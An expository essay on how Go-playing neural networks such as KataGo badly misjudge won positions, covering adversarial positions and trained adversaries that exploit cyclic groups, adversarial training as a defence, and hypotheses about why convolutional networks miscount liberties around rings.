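Two networks with the same blind spot agree, and a tester who looks for disagreements finds nothing. Counting how often two judges find the same errors does not solve the problem. Suppose a network makes 100 large misjudgements in a test set, of which 75 fall in a blind spot that both judges share. Each judge finds 80% of the other 25, or 20 errors, and they find 16 of these in common. If the judges were independent, the usual estimate of the total would be

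20 × 20 / 16 = 25.

This is the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Here it gives the exact number of errors that the judges can find but leaves out the other 75. A tester therefore learns more from a judge that works differently from the network, even if it plays worse overall.

### Human analysis and sudden jumps

Human players can judge some unsolved positions. They can often recognise that a group is dead without reading every variation, and then check the few lines that matter. Their judgement depends on having considered the best defence, which not everyone who first praised Lee Sedol's wedge at move 78 had done. Human analysis is slow, and people tend to examine positions that already look strange, so it can establish that particular errors exist but not how common they are. Many analysts now work with Go programs, so their conclusions may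 not be independent of the networks.

A sudden jump in value can reveal a large misjudgement without a second judge, even if nobody knows who was winning. Suppose that, in a game without draws, both players choose moves that preserve the true result, yet Black's value rises from 0.05 to 0.95. Either Black was winning all along and the first value was a large misjudgement, or White was winning all along and the second value was, because it gave White only 0.05.

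A later fall in a network's value shows that it misjudged the earlier position only if neither player made a mistake in between, which is difficult to show. AlphaGo's value fell at move 87 of its fourth game against Lee Sedol, but most analysts think that AlphaGo had lost a won game with move 79, so the fall doesn't prove that the network misjudged the position before move 79. A tester has to go back through the line and try other moves for the side whose value fell, which again requires one of the other substitutes for a solution.

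In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, Wu, posting as lightvector, explains that the real blind spot is sometimes a deeper move than the one missed just before a jump in value. Suppose KataGo rejects a good sacrifice because it overlooks Black's follow-up four moves later. Its value stays low when a user plays the sacrifice and rises only when the user plays the follow-up. The user can find the follow-up by stepping through the variation and comparing the values along it. A blind spot that lasts until the end of the game produces no jump before the final positions, where the stones left on the board determine the result.

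### KataGo's prediction of its own error

KataGo's network also predicts how far its value is likely to be from its values later in the game. In Spight's thread, mitsun suggested in 2018 that a network could output a variance along with its winrate. In the same discussion, dfan said he was working on a way for networks to report confidence in their results, which might also help guide a search. KataGo's analysis program now reports two numbers, rawStWrError for the winrate and rawStScoreError for the score, which its documentation describes as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty about a position.

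Růžička gives the training target for the first of these. Let S(t + k) be the value that a search finds k moves later in the game. The target combines the current search value with the later ones:

T = (1 − λ) Σ λᵏ S(t + k), with λ = 5/6,

where k runs from 0 upward. The label for the predicted error is (V − T)². The current search value has a weight of 1/6, and each later one counts for five sixths as much as the one before, so on average the target looks five moves ahead. As with the value output, the best prediction for positions that look alike is the average of their labels.

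*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) trains a similar output to predict the squared difference between the network's value and a reward recorded in self-play. *Learning to Stop* (2020) trains two networks to predict whether more search is worthwhile, one given only the board and the other also given the current state of the search. The program stops searching when the predicted uncertainty is low. According to Růžička, this method treats the result of the longest search as the truth.

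KataGo's search uses the predicted error to weight its evaluations, or playouts. Each evaluation vᵢ receives a weight wᵢ, which is larger when the predicted error is smaller, and a move's average becomes

Q = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If one evaluation is 0.05 with a weight of 1.5 and another is 0.95 with a weight of 0.5, the weighted average Q is 0.275, while the ordinary average is 0.5. The weighting improves the search if the first evaluation is more reliable. If the first evaluation is a large misjudgement with a low predicted error, the weighting makes the average worse.

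Whether the prediction can flag a large misjudgement depends on how soon a search reveals the mistake. Suppose V is 0.05, and the search values along the game stay at 0.05 until they jump to 0.95. If they jump after two moves, T is 0.675 and differs from V by 0.625. The difference is only 0.145 if they jump after ten moves, and 0.004 after thirty. If no search reveals the mistake, the label is zero and the network learns that its wrong value is reliable.

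In Spight's thread, moha raised the more basic objection that a winrate should already include any error estimate that comes from the same source. If there was reason to doubt a winrate of 60%, the network should have given a value closer to 50%. Spight answered that the error term does not disappear just because the average stays the same. He is right for values near 0.5. Suppose two positions both have V = 0.5, and five moves later one is still worth 0.5 while a capturing race has taken the other to 0 or 1. The expected error is close to 0 for the first position and close to 0.5 for the second.

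moha's objection is stronger for values near 0 and 1. Suppose V is the correct average of the later values for a set of positions that look alike to the network. Since those values lie between 0 and 1, their mean squared distance from V is at most V(1 − V). The root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 0.3 at V = 0.1, 0.1 at V = 0.01 and 0.03 at V = 0.001. It would be contradictory for a network to give a value of 0.01 and also predict an error of 0.9. If the network could detect an error that large, training would have raised the value.

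A tester could still use the predicted errors to choose which positions to examine, starting with the highest. Among positions with V = 0.01, a predicted error of 0.1 would mean that about one in a hundred is actually won, whereas a predicted error of 0.01 would mean that almost none are. This method would find kinds of misjudgement that searches had often corrected during training, but miss those they had never corrected. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether won positions with very low values have higher predicted errors than lost positions with the same values.

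Růžička planned to train an error output for CrazyAra but ran out of time. His labels treated the result of a 400-position search as the truth, an assumption he concedes is false but considers a good approximation. He did test a related method from KataGo that directs more search to moves whose evaluations vary widely. None of his versions beat the unmodified program in chess or crazyhouse, a chess variant where players can put captured pieces back on the board. KataGo's gains from such methods may therefore not carry over to other games.

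### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a famous Go problem, has been through nearly all of these tests. The collection dates from 1713 and is by Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the strongest recognised player in Japan at the time. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the score if both sides play perfectly. The main line contains an unusual formation called a hanezeki, huge trades, and races between large groups in which a single liberty can decide the outcome. Some early choices matter only a hundred moves later. People have written whole books about the problem without settling it.

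In 2019 Wu wrote on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that, as far as he knew, all earlier Go programs had also almost completely failed to understand the problem, including KataGo's own network from its 19-day training run. They missed many of the key moves because the shapes were so unusual, and their general knowledge was of little use in fights that required such precision. Those programs would often have agreed with each other, but their agreement would not have been evidence that they were right.

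Wu then trained KataGo on the problem itself. He started from the strongest network of the 19-day run and continued for a week on the same 28 GPUs. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, included so that the network would still play them well. About one in six of the games from the problem began at its initial position, and the rest began at random points in variations from earlier human solutions or in lines that KataGo itself had come to choose.

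Wu gave the network no human opinions about which moves were good or who was ahead. He did change komi from game to game, setting it close to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value. With a fixed komi, a player 20 points ahead could waste several points and still win, so the network would learn nothing about the waste from the result. When komi was close to fair, losing even a point or two could decide the game.

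During the week, KataGo repeatedly switched between variations that people knew. It rediscovered the guzumi, one of the oddest moves in the human main line, only in the last few days. By the end it responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found and apparently refuted a few of their side variations.

It also proposed three new moves in the main line. In the best human solution, Black won by 3 points. With the new moves, KataGo estimated that White wins by 2, or at least by 1. The exact margin was uncertain partly because the problem uses Japanese rules, and scores under those rules often differ by one point from scores under the rules KataGo used at the time. Early human study seemed to support the moves, but Wu did not claim that the problem was solved.

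People had found moves that every program missed, and the retrained program then found moves that people had missed. The program's analysis was not fully independent of the human analysis, because most of the training games on the problem started from human variations or from lines KataGo had developed from them. Wu asked whether a network trained only from the initial position would have explored enough to find the same moves, or would have got stuck. He called the experiment informal, and he had no second training run to compare it with.

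The special training did not remove all the large errors. In a few lines, the new network's estimates were still far too confident or not confident enough compared with the values Wu got by playing them out. In others, the search needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Wu gave no win probabilities for either network, so it is unclear how many of these errors before or after the training would count as large misjudgements.

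He later made a milder version of this training part of KataGo's regular development. In 2021, lightvector invited players to send in variations containing blind spots, which he added to the training about once a month. KataGo starts self-play games from those positions and forms its own estimates from the results. If a move it had overlooked does well in these games, the network learns to consider it. If a move wins only with follow-ups that KataGo also overlooks, it will keep losing those games unless the submitted variations include the follow-ups.

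## Positions and opponents built to expose large errors

The blind spots that players sent to lightvector had turned up in games and problems they happened to be studying. Finds like these prove that a network makes large misjudgements. They do not show how bad its worst errors are, or whether an opponent could bring one about on purpose. Let D be an ordinary source of positions, such as self-play games, and S the set of all won positions that can arise in legal play. Then

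Frequency: F = P(V(s) < 0.1) for a won position s drawn at random from D.

Worst case: M = the largest value of −ln V(s) for any s in S.

A random sample from D gives an estimate of F but only a lower bound on M, which may be far too low if the worst positions hardly ever occur in D. KataGo's strongest network in 2022 had learned from about 56.6 million self-play games, and players had used the program since 2019. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that, as far as they knew, nobody before them had exploited the weaknesses they found. A program they trained only to beat that network learned to exploit one weakness within about 92,000 games, and another learned to exploit a second within about a million.

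A directed search also gives only a lower bound on M, since a better search might find a worse error. It cannot estimate F, because it selects for errors.

### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for errors by adding stones to positions from real games. They added one stone, or one of each colour, and left the same player to move. Each added stone had to be meaningless, gaining its owner no more than a pass would. The usual example is a stone deep inside settled territory. The winning chances and the best move should therefore stay the same.

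Since nobody knows the true results, an examiner judges the positions. It is KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits, the strongest program in the study. Let V be the value given by the network under test, E the examiner's value, s the original position and s′ the altered one. An attack on the value succeeds if

|V(s) − E(s)| ≤ 0.15,

|E(s′) − E(s)| ≤ 0.1,

|V(s′) − E(s′)| ≥ d.

An attack on the value estimate succeeds if the network evaluates the original position about right, the examiner rates the original and the altered position s′ about equally, and the network is off by at least d on s′. An attack on the policy succeeds if, according to the examiner, the network's preferred move in s′ lowers its winning chances by at least d, although the move it chose in the original position would still have been good.

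At d = 0.9, one of the two values must be 0.1 or lower and the other 0.9 or higher, because both lie between 0 and 1. If the examiner favours the right player, these cases are large misjudgements, except for values of exactly 0.1. Cases at d = 0.5 or 0.7 may not be large misjudgements, even when the examiner favours the right player.

An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, far too many to examine with 800 visits each. Lan and colleagues therefore work backwards from the end of the game. A stone that gains something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, so they can rule it out for the earlier positions. They also use the fact that any successful s′ satisfies

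|V(s′) − E(s)| ≥ |V(s′) − E(s′)| − |E(s′) − E(s)| ≥ d − 0.1.

Checking the left side eliminates more than 99% of the candidates and takes one evaluation by the tested network, with no new examination. To attack KataGo's value at d = 0.7, the search evaluated about 45,000 altered positions per game with the raw network and about 300 with the examiner.

The main test used 99 games by AlphaGo programs and leading human players. With up to two added stones, the attacks on KataGo's raw network succeeded in these shares of games:

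| Required error d | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 48% |

The 94% is the share of games in which the search found at least one position that KataGo misjudges, not the share of altered positions it misjudges. The search had to go through tens of thousands of altered positions per game, so the errors may be very rare even among them.

Lan and colleagues also attacked the programs Leela Zero, ELF and CGI. At d = 0.7, attacks on the value succeeded in 84%, 87% and 100% of games, respectively. KataGo is by far the strongest of the four players and had the most robust policy, but its value was easier to attack than those of Leela Zero and ELF.

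Search made the attacks harder. This table covers KataGo on 19 of the games, with d = 0.5:

| Visits | Value | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The last row corresponds to 11 and 13 games. In one of them, Black could capture a large group by playing at E1. After the researchers added two stones near the edge, KataGo with 50 visits played E11 instead, which saved four stones and gave up the capture.

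Although the researchers use KataGo to check KataGo, many shared errors are not counted. If the examiner makes the same mistake in s′, its value for s′ moves away from its value for s, and the search rejects the example. To lose fewer examples this way, the researchers also have the examiner try its best move from the original position. The check fails if the examiner misjudges both positions in the same way, so they asked three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, to review 100 randomly selected examples.

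The players soon agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and accepted the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. With the original move as a hint, they could confirm every losing move by a raw network but only 70% of those by programs with search, so the remaining 30% depend on the examiner's judgement.

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the altered record implies that KataGo has just wasted a move, which it would not normally do. They add that an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves would have simpler ways to win. The move history does affect the network's choices. In the E1 example, the raw network finds the right move if the input gives White's last move as E3. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of the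 two-stone attack fell from 100% to 89%.

The objection applies more to matches than to analysis, since a user can ask a program to evaluate any legal position. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to lead a program into the positions they found.

### Training an opponent to win by passing

Wang and colleagues trained opponents, called adversaries, that had to use ordinary play to reach positions KataGo misjudges. An adversary can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot access its weights. It plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

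The adversary uses a modified tree search that follows the usual selection rule on the adversary's turns and samples a move from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns. The search therefore favors moves that work against KataGo, even if a better player could refute them. The adversary's network is small and starts with random weights, and at first it would lose every game against a strong KataGo. So it trains against an early version and moves on to a stronger one each time it wins more than half its games.

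The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's raw network by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing time as training KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under the computer rules used here, all stones still on the board then count as alive, except those trapped inside groups that would survive even if their owner never moved again. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo surrounded nearly everything else and passed without capturing the scattered stones. The adversary passed too and won, because areas that contained its stones did not count as KataGo's territory.

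In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of them. After its last move, its network always gave it a winning chance above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before KataGo lost by 86.

The exact value of these 247 positions follows from the rules, because the adversary can win at once by passing. The network puts the adversary's chance of winning below 0.005, which is a large misjudgement even at the stricter threshold of 0.01 and gives a log loss above 5.3.

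Lan and colleagues object that human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. By that standard, KataGo won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games, and that its options for more human-like passing were turned off. KataGo's developer estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training data used nearly identical rules.

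The error is real, because the rules determine which player has a won position and KataGo's network receives the rules as an input. But it is weak evidence about how well KataGo evaluates groups, since KataGo had surrounded enough territory to win by human scoring. The error also disappears with a little search. At 8 visits the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

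### Capturing a ring of stones

To block this trick, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves outside its secure territory. The first adversary then lost every game. They trained a second adversary against the modified program, gradually raising KataGo's search limit to 131,072 visits. This adversary learned to capture large cyclic groups. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

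| KataGo's visits per move | Passing restricted | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays above human level from about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. The last two win rates are too uncertain to show how much the final tenfold increase in visits helped, since their 95% intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from 58% to 84%.

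The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Yet it lost to a novice on the research team and reached only about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, on the Go server KGS. Its results against KataGo therefore reflect a specific weakness in KataGo, and no one could have predicted them from an Elo rating.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, analysed a typical game against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Before move 10, KataGo already estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group, connecting its own stones into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it did not and lost by 83.5 points.

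In the adversary's wins, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and this value often collapses only one move before the capture. But many of the earlier values are correct under perfect play. In Pelrine's example, KataGo still had a won position at move 150, so a value of 99% there was not a large misjudgement, even though it was a bad forecast of the result against this opponent. The large misjudgement began when KataGo missed its last chance to save the ring.

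This stretch is usually short. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. These games last around 300 moves, so even here the badly misjudged positions may make up only 2% or 3% of the total.

The adversary adapted to deeper search by setting traps that take longer to close. In ten positions where KataGo had a last chance to win, it chose a losing move every time at 1,600 visits but found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. In five such positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

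The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it had room to build a ring. Exact solutions for 7 by 7 Go would not have revealed this weakness.

### Move 248

One of the games on the team's web page *Game analysis* has a much less stable value. KataGo played White with 4,096 visits per move and gave itself these chances:

| Move | KataGo's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
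| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured KataGo's group on move 273 and won by 140.5 points.

The swings came during a ko fight. In a ko, the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants to retake must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. One ignored threat can decide the fight, so the true result may change quickly if the players make mistakes.

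If all six values favoured the right player, White must have thrown away a won position three times and Black twice, all within 25 moves. That is possible, because the adversary generally plays badly. If there were fewer decisive mistakes, at least one of the values favoured the wrong player. Any such value would be a large misjudgement, since each of the six puts one player below 0.1. The least extreme, 91% for White at move 248, puts Black at 0.09.

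The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. This suggests that some of the swings were KataGo's errors, but the adversary's value function may be wrong too. Only an analysis of the best play in each position could identify the wrong values. KataGo's estimates came from a search of 4,096 visits, so the raw network's lack of look-ahead cannot explain the instability.

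### Human players and other programs

A person can carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. Pelrine learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also won after giving it 3, 5 and 9 extra stones at the start. With a nine-stone advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move.

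He first makes a small group for the program to surround. He then encloses the resulting ring and secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and Tencent's FineArt.

These wins show that the weakness does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. They also make it unlikely that the adversary exploited an accident in one network's weights, since the other programs were trained separately.

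The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 rollouts. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting the other programs' moves. A human attacker can adjust the plan, so the low transfer rates understate how far the programs share the weakness. Even a few wins are remarkable for such a poor player.

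Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained a similar opponent against a private Go-playing copy of AlphaZero, a program KataGo's developers had no part in. The opponent won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% against the network with a search of 800 visits.

### Networks trained to resist

The obvious remedy is to train on the positions that cause the errors. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with cyclic groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against KataGo, even when KataGo used only modest search.

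But further training against a defended network from May 2023 brought the adversary's win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest with later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also tried their own, more thorough defence, in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

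| Defended network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

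Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against all the earlier adversaries, but it still lost to newly trained ones. The new attacks differed in the size and position of the ring or in the shape of the stones inside it. These differences are slight to a human player, who can defend against each version about as easily, but the network did not generalise as well. Replacing its convolutional layers with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either.

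The gift attack is the one clear exception to the cyclic pattern. KataGo, expecting to take one stone back, plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. That recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The adversary arranges the board so that capturing the two stones brings one of its own dead groups back to life. The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

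Unlike the best cyclic attacks, the gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches longer. A directed search for errors can therefore find ones that differ greatly in how well KataGo can avoid them by searching longer.

The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks in some settings. The new adversary in the last two rows needed less than 5% of the defended network's training computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but its training stalled before it could win consistently at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the network to resist them.

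### Calibration when an opponent chooses the positions

None of these attacks shows that KataGo's values are poorly calibrated in ordinary games. Against the cyclic adversary, KataGo with 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games, but its estimated win probability stayed above 99% for most of a typical loss, a gap of about 96 percentage points. Such games are so rare in ordinary play that they would barely affect an overall calibration score. The positions fall outside normal self-play, so the network had almost no examples of them to learn from.

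The gap also doesn't prove that the network missed its training target, because that target came from games KataGo played against itself, not against the adversary. If neither side tried to capture the ring in self-play, a 99% forecast could be accurate for those games and still be a large misjudgement of any position where the ring was already lost.

Errors in positions that a value estimate was never meant to cover still matter in a match, because the opponent chooses half the moves, and one who knows where the value is wrong will steer the game there. Self-play only partly protects against this, because it corrects only the mistakes that KataGo itself can find and exploit. Pelrine's wins show that an outside player can make a very rare kind of position appear in almost every game.

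How much these errors matter depends on how the program is used. Someone reviewing a game between two amateurs will seldom meet a large cyclic group, so the frequency F is more relevant to them. A program that accepts games from anyone on a public server has to cope with opponents who have read about the attack. Publishing the weakness can also change how often such positions occur.

Testing calibration separately on cyclic groups would help only if the test covered enough kinds of them. For example, the original adversary's games would have been a misleading test set for KataGo's May 2024 network. The network had learned to handle that version of the attack, but a new adversary with a larger, more elongated ring still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

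## Why networks misjudge some won positions

Researchers have proposed several causes for errors like KataGo's with large cyclic groups. More than one may be right, because a network can learn a wrong rule for one reason and training can fail to correct it for another.

### Rare positions count for little in training

Training minimises the average loss over the positions that self-play produces, so each kind of position influences the network in proportion to how often it occurs. Wu estimates that large cyclic groups that are not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He writes that in top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually reported in the Go news.

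Suppose one game in 1,000 contains such a group, and the network misjudges it for 8 of the game's 300 moves, about as long as in the adversary's wins over KataGo at 10 million visits. The error then affects one position in 37,500. If the network gives the winning player a 0.01 chance of winning in each, the error adds 4.6/37,500, or 0.00012, to the average log loss. That is about a thirtieth of the extra loss from the hidden class in the earlier calibration example. A change to the weights that helps ordinary positions very slightly can easily lower the average loss more than one that corrects the misjudgement of rings.

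The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing how often such positions appear in training. After KataGo's training run began using positions with cyclic groups to start a few tenths of a percent of self-play games, the network's values and policy for many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu infers that these groups must have been much rarer than that before, because such a small share was enough for the network to start learning. Some tactical cases were harder to learn than others.

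The flying dagger, a complicated corner opening, is a similar case. It was a known weakness of earlier programs, and KataGo's training included hand-made positions to correct it. Tseng's team later trained a new Go program without those positions. *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, reports that the professional Ryan Li beat this program after playing the flying dagger. The program won the rematch, in which Li had agreed to avoid the opening. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that programs need many examples of certain positions, and that ordinary self-play does not supply them.

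The network evaluates most middlegame positions well even though nearly all of them are new to it, so rarity does not explain why it misjudges rings. Training on more examples does not fully solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues conclude that their network had not learned to represent cyclic shapes in general, even after nine rounds of training against adversaries that build rings.

KataGo does, however, show signs of partial learning. In February 2024 its developer added positions from two newer attacks to the training. The newer cyclic attack's win rate then fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first such addition. The network's earlier learning about rings may have helped, or the newer attack may have been easier to block because it nearly always used the same shape inside the ring.

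### Self-play can confirm a wrong value

A second explanation is that the training labels can reinforce the network's errors. Playing a position out can hide an error because the same network plays both sides, and the results of such games also become the value labels in training. If the network evaluates a vulnerable ring as safe, neither player acts on the danger and the ring's owner usually wins. Training on those wins keeps the network's estimate of the attacker's chances low, so the next games go the same way.

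The strength of this effect depends on how often the attacker finds the capture by chance. Suppose the capture takes three exact moves and the attacker plays each with probability 0.05. The attacker then succeeds in one in 8,000 games with a vulnerable ring. KataGo's strongest network of 2022 was trained on 56.6 million games. At Wu's upper limit of 0.1%, at most 56,600 of them contained such a ring, and about seven would include the capture. With a probability of 0.3 per move, about 1,500 games would include it, but the attacker would still win only 2.7% of the games with a ring. In both cases, a value function that predicts self-play perfectly makes a large misjudgement.

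Self-play can miss such weaknesses, even though each player profits from the other's mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. But those forms rely on players who can find the best reply to their opponents' earlier play, while KataGo finds only the replies that its own network and a limited search produce.

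The adversaries found the capture after far fewer games than KataGo had played against itself, which supports the argument. Tseng and colleagues say self-play is a likely remaining cause, because playing a single opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration.

However, the seeded games show that self-play does not always repeat the network's misjudgements. KataGo's network still guided both players in those games, yet its values improved. If self-play could only repeat the old misjudgement, more rings would have produced more wrong labels. The improvement may be partly because the games began with the attack already under way. If only one exact move remains and the attacker plays it with probability 0.05, the capture succeeds in one game in 20, compared with one in 8,000 when three such moves are needed. After a capture, the defender's labels for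 who owns each point would also show which group had died.

Training on self-play is not necessary for this error. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on human games, without self-play, and it too evaluated many captured rings as alive (experiment below). This evidence has a gap as well, because strong human players presumably protect a threatened ring in time, so most rings in human games would also survive.

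Breaking the loop requires exploration over several moves. Random noise on a single move does little if the attacker returns to its usual choices on the next. A developer can start games close to the capture, make one player follow a suspected winning line, or train a separate opponent only to beat the current network. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that maintain a population of different strategies, or that approximate an equilibrium directly, as DeepNash did for the board game Stratego. Their experiments did not include these methods.

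### Counting liberties around a ring

A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about one end of a group takes many layers to reach the other. Wu hypothesises that the network has learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total from the eastern neighbour and passes the sum west, and it does the same in the other directions.

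For a simple version, number the stones of a group in order and let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i. After T steps of message passing, the count at stone i is

C(T) = ℓᵢ + Σ (ℓᵢ₋ₖ + ℓᵢ₊ₖ), for k from 1 to T.

On a line, the terms beyond the two ends are zero. On a ring, the numbering wraps around, so the same stones come up again. Take eight stones, of which the first, fourth and sixth have one liberty each. The group has three liberties, and the count at the first stone develops like this:

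| Steps | Eight stones in a line | Eight stones in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 3 | 13 |
| 24 | 3 | 19 |

The count stops at three on the line, but on the ring every full lap adds three liberties from each direction, so the group appears further and further from capture. Branching alone doesn't cause this error, because a message that never turns back can return to a stone it has already passed only by going around a ring.

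The network should not misjudge a real ring of eight stones around one point. Wu notes that such small rings are extremely common, that a few layers are enough to recognise them, and that the network must recognise them to find eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. In a large ring, however, the network can count the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose the ring has 28 stones and five liberties, and information moves two points per block of layers. After 25 blocks, the count at each stone includes liberties from up to 50 steps away in each direction. This total covers 101 stones, with each stone in the ring included three or four times, so the average count is about 18. Removing one stone from the ring would bring the count back to about five.

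The correct rule would keep a record of the points it has already counted. That takes more of the network's capacity, and Wu thinks it would hardly be worth it when the simpler rule works in more than 99.9% of games. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to search a graph and forget to mark the nodes already visited, so the code works on trees but fails on graphs with loops. Unlike the example, Wu's version of the rule also subtracts something for an empty point that the same group borders on several sides.

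His main evidence comes from editing positions. In many positions that KataGo misjudges, the error disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. It makes no difference whether most of the ring's liberties are outside it or shared with the group inside. *Adversarial Policies* includes similar pairs of positions that differ only in the colour or place of one or two stones. The two boards in one pair have the same score, liberties, group statuses and best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate them very differently. This is strong evidence that the ring itself matters, because little else differs between the boards.

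Wu also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. All three badly misjudged cyclic groups. Like KataGo, these programs combined convolutional networks with self-play, so these results cannot show which of the two is responsible.

Wu is more than 70% confident that, even if the details of his explanation are wrong, a convolutional network with too few examples learned a rule that fails for rings. He says he has no explicit evidence or confirmation of the specific way of counting.

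A participant in the same discussion doubted that miscounting fully explains the errors, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo fails only when a large ring is present. His reply answers the objection about interior liberties, but it does not show that the network counts anything. It could instead misjudge rings because it treats any large enclosing shape as safe territory, and breaking the ring would remove that error too.

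The history of the attack suggests that KataGo's raw network can also misjudge the safety of large groups that do not form rings. After about 220 million training steps, the cyclic adversary was already beating KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by capturing large groups that had few liberties. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, most of these groups were not rings. The adversary surrounded them with ko fights and with single stones that KataGo could have captured, and KataGo sometimes filled one of its own last two liberties. This early attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, whereas the errors that rings produce persist with much more search.

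KataGo also misjudged a group that was one stone short of a complete ring. Under the simplest version of the hypothesis, the gap should stop the messages. The hypothesis can still explain this case if the network passes counts between stones that the opponent cannot separate, as well as between stones that touch. But additions like this make the hypothesis harder to test.

Another difficulty is that KataGo does not have to count small numbers of liberties, because its input already marks the stones of groups that have one, two or three. If the network overcounted only liberties, this information should correct it as the attacker closes in, yet KataGo's value often collapses just one move before the capture. Miscounted eyes would explain this late collapse better. A group with two eyes is normally safe however few other liberties it has, so a network that counted one eye twice around a ring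 could keep its value high until very late. Wu suspects that networks miscount eyes in the same way as liberties, and considers eyes easier to study because usually only the difference between none, one and two matters.

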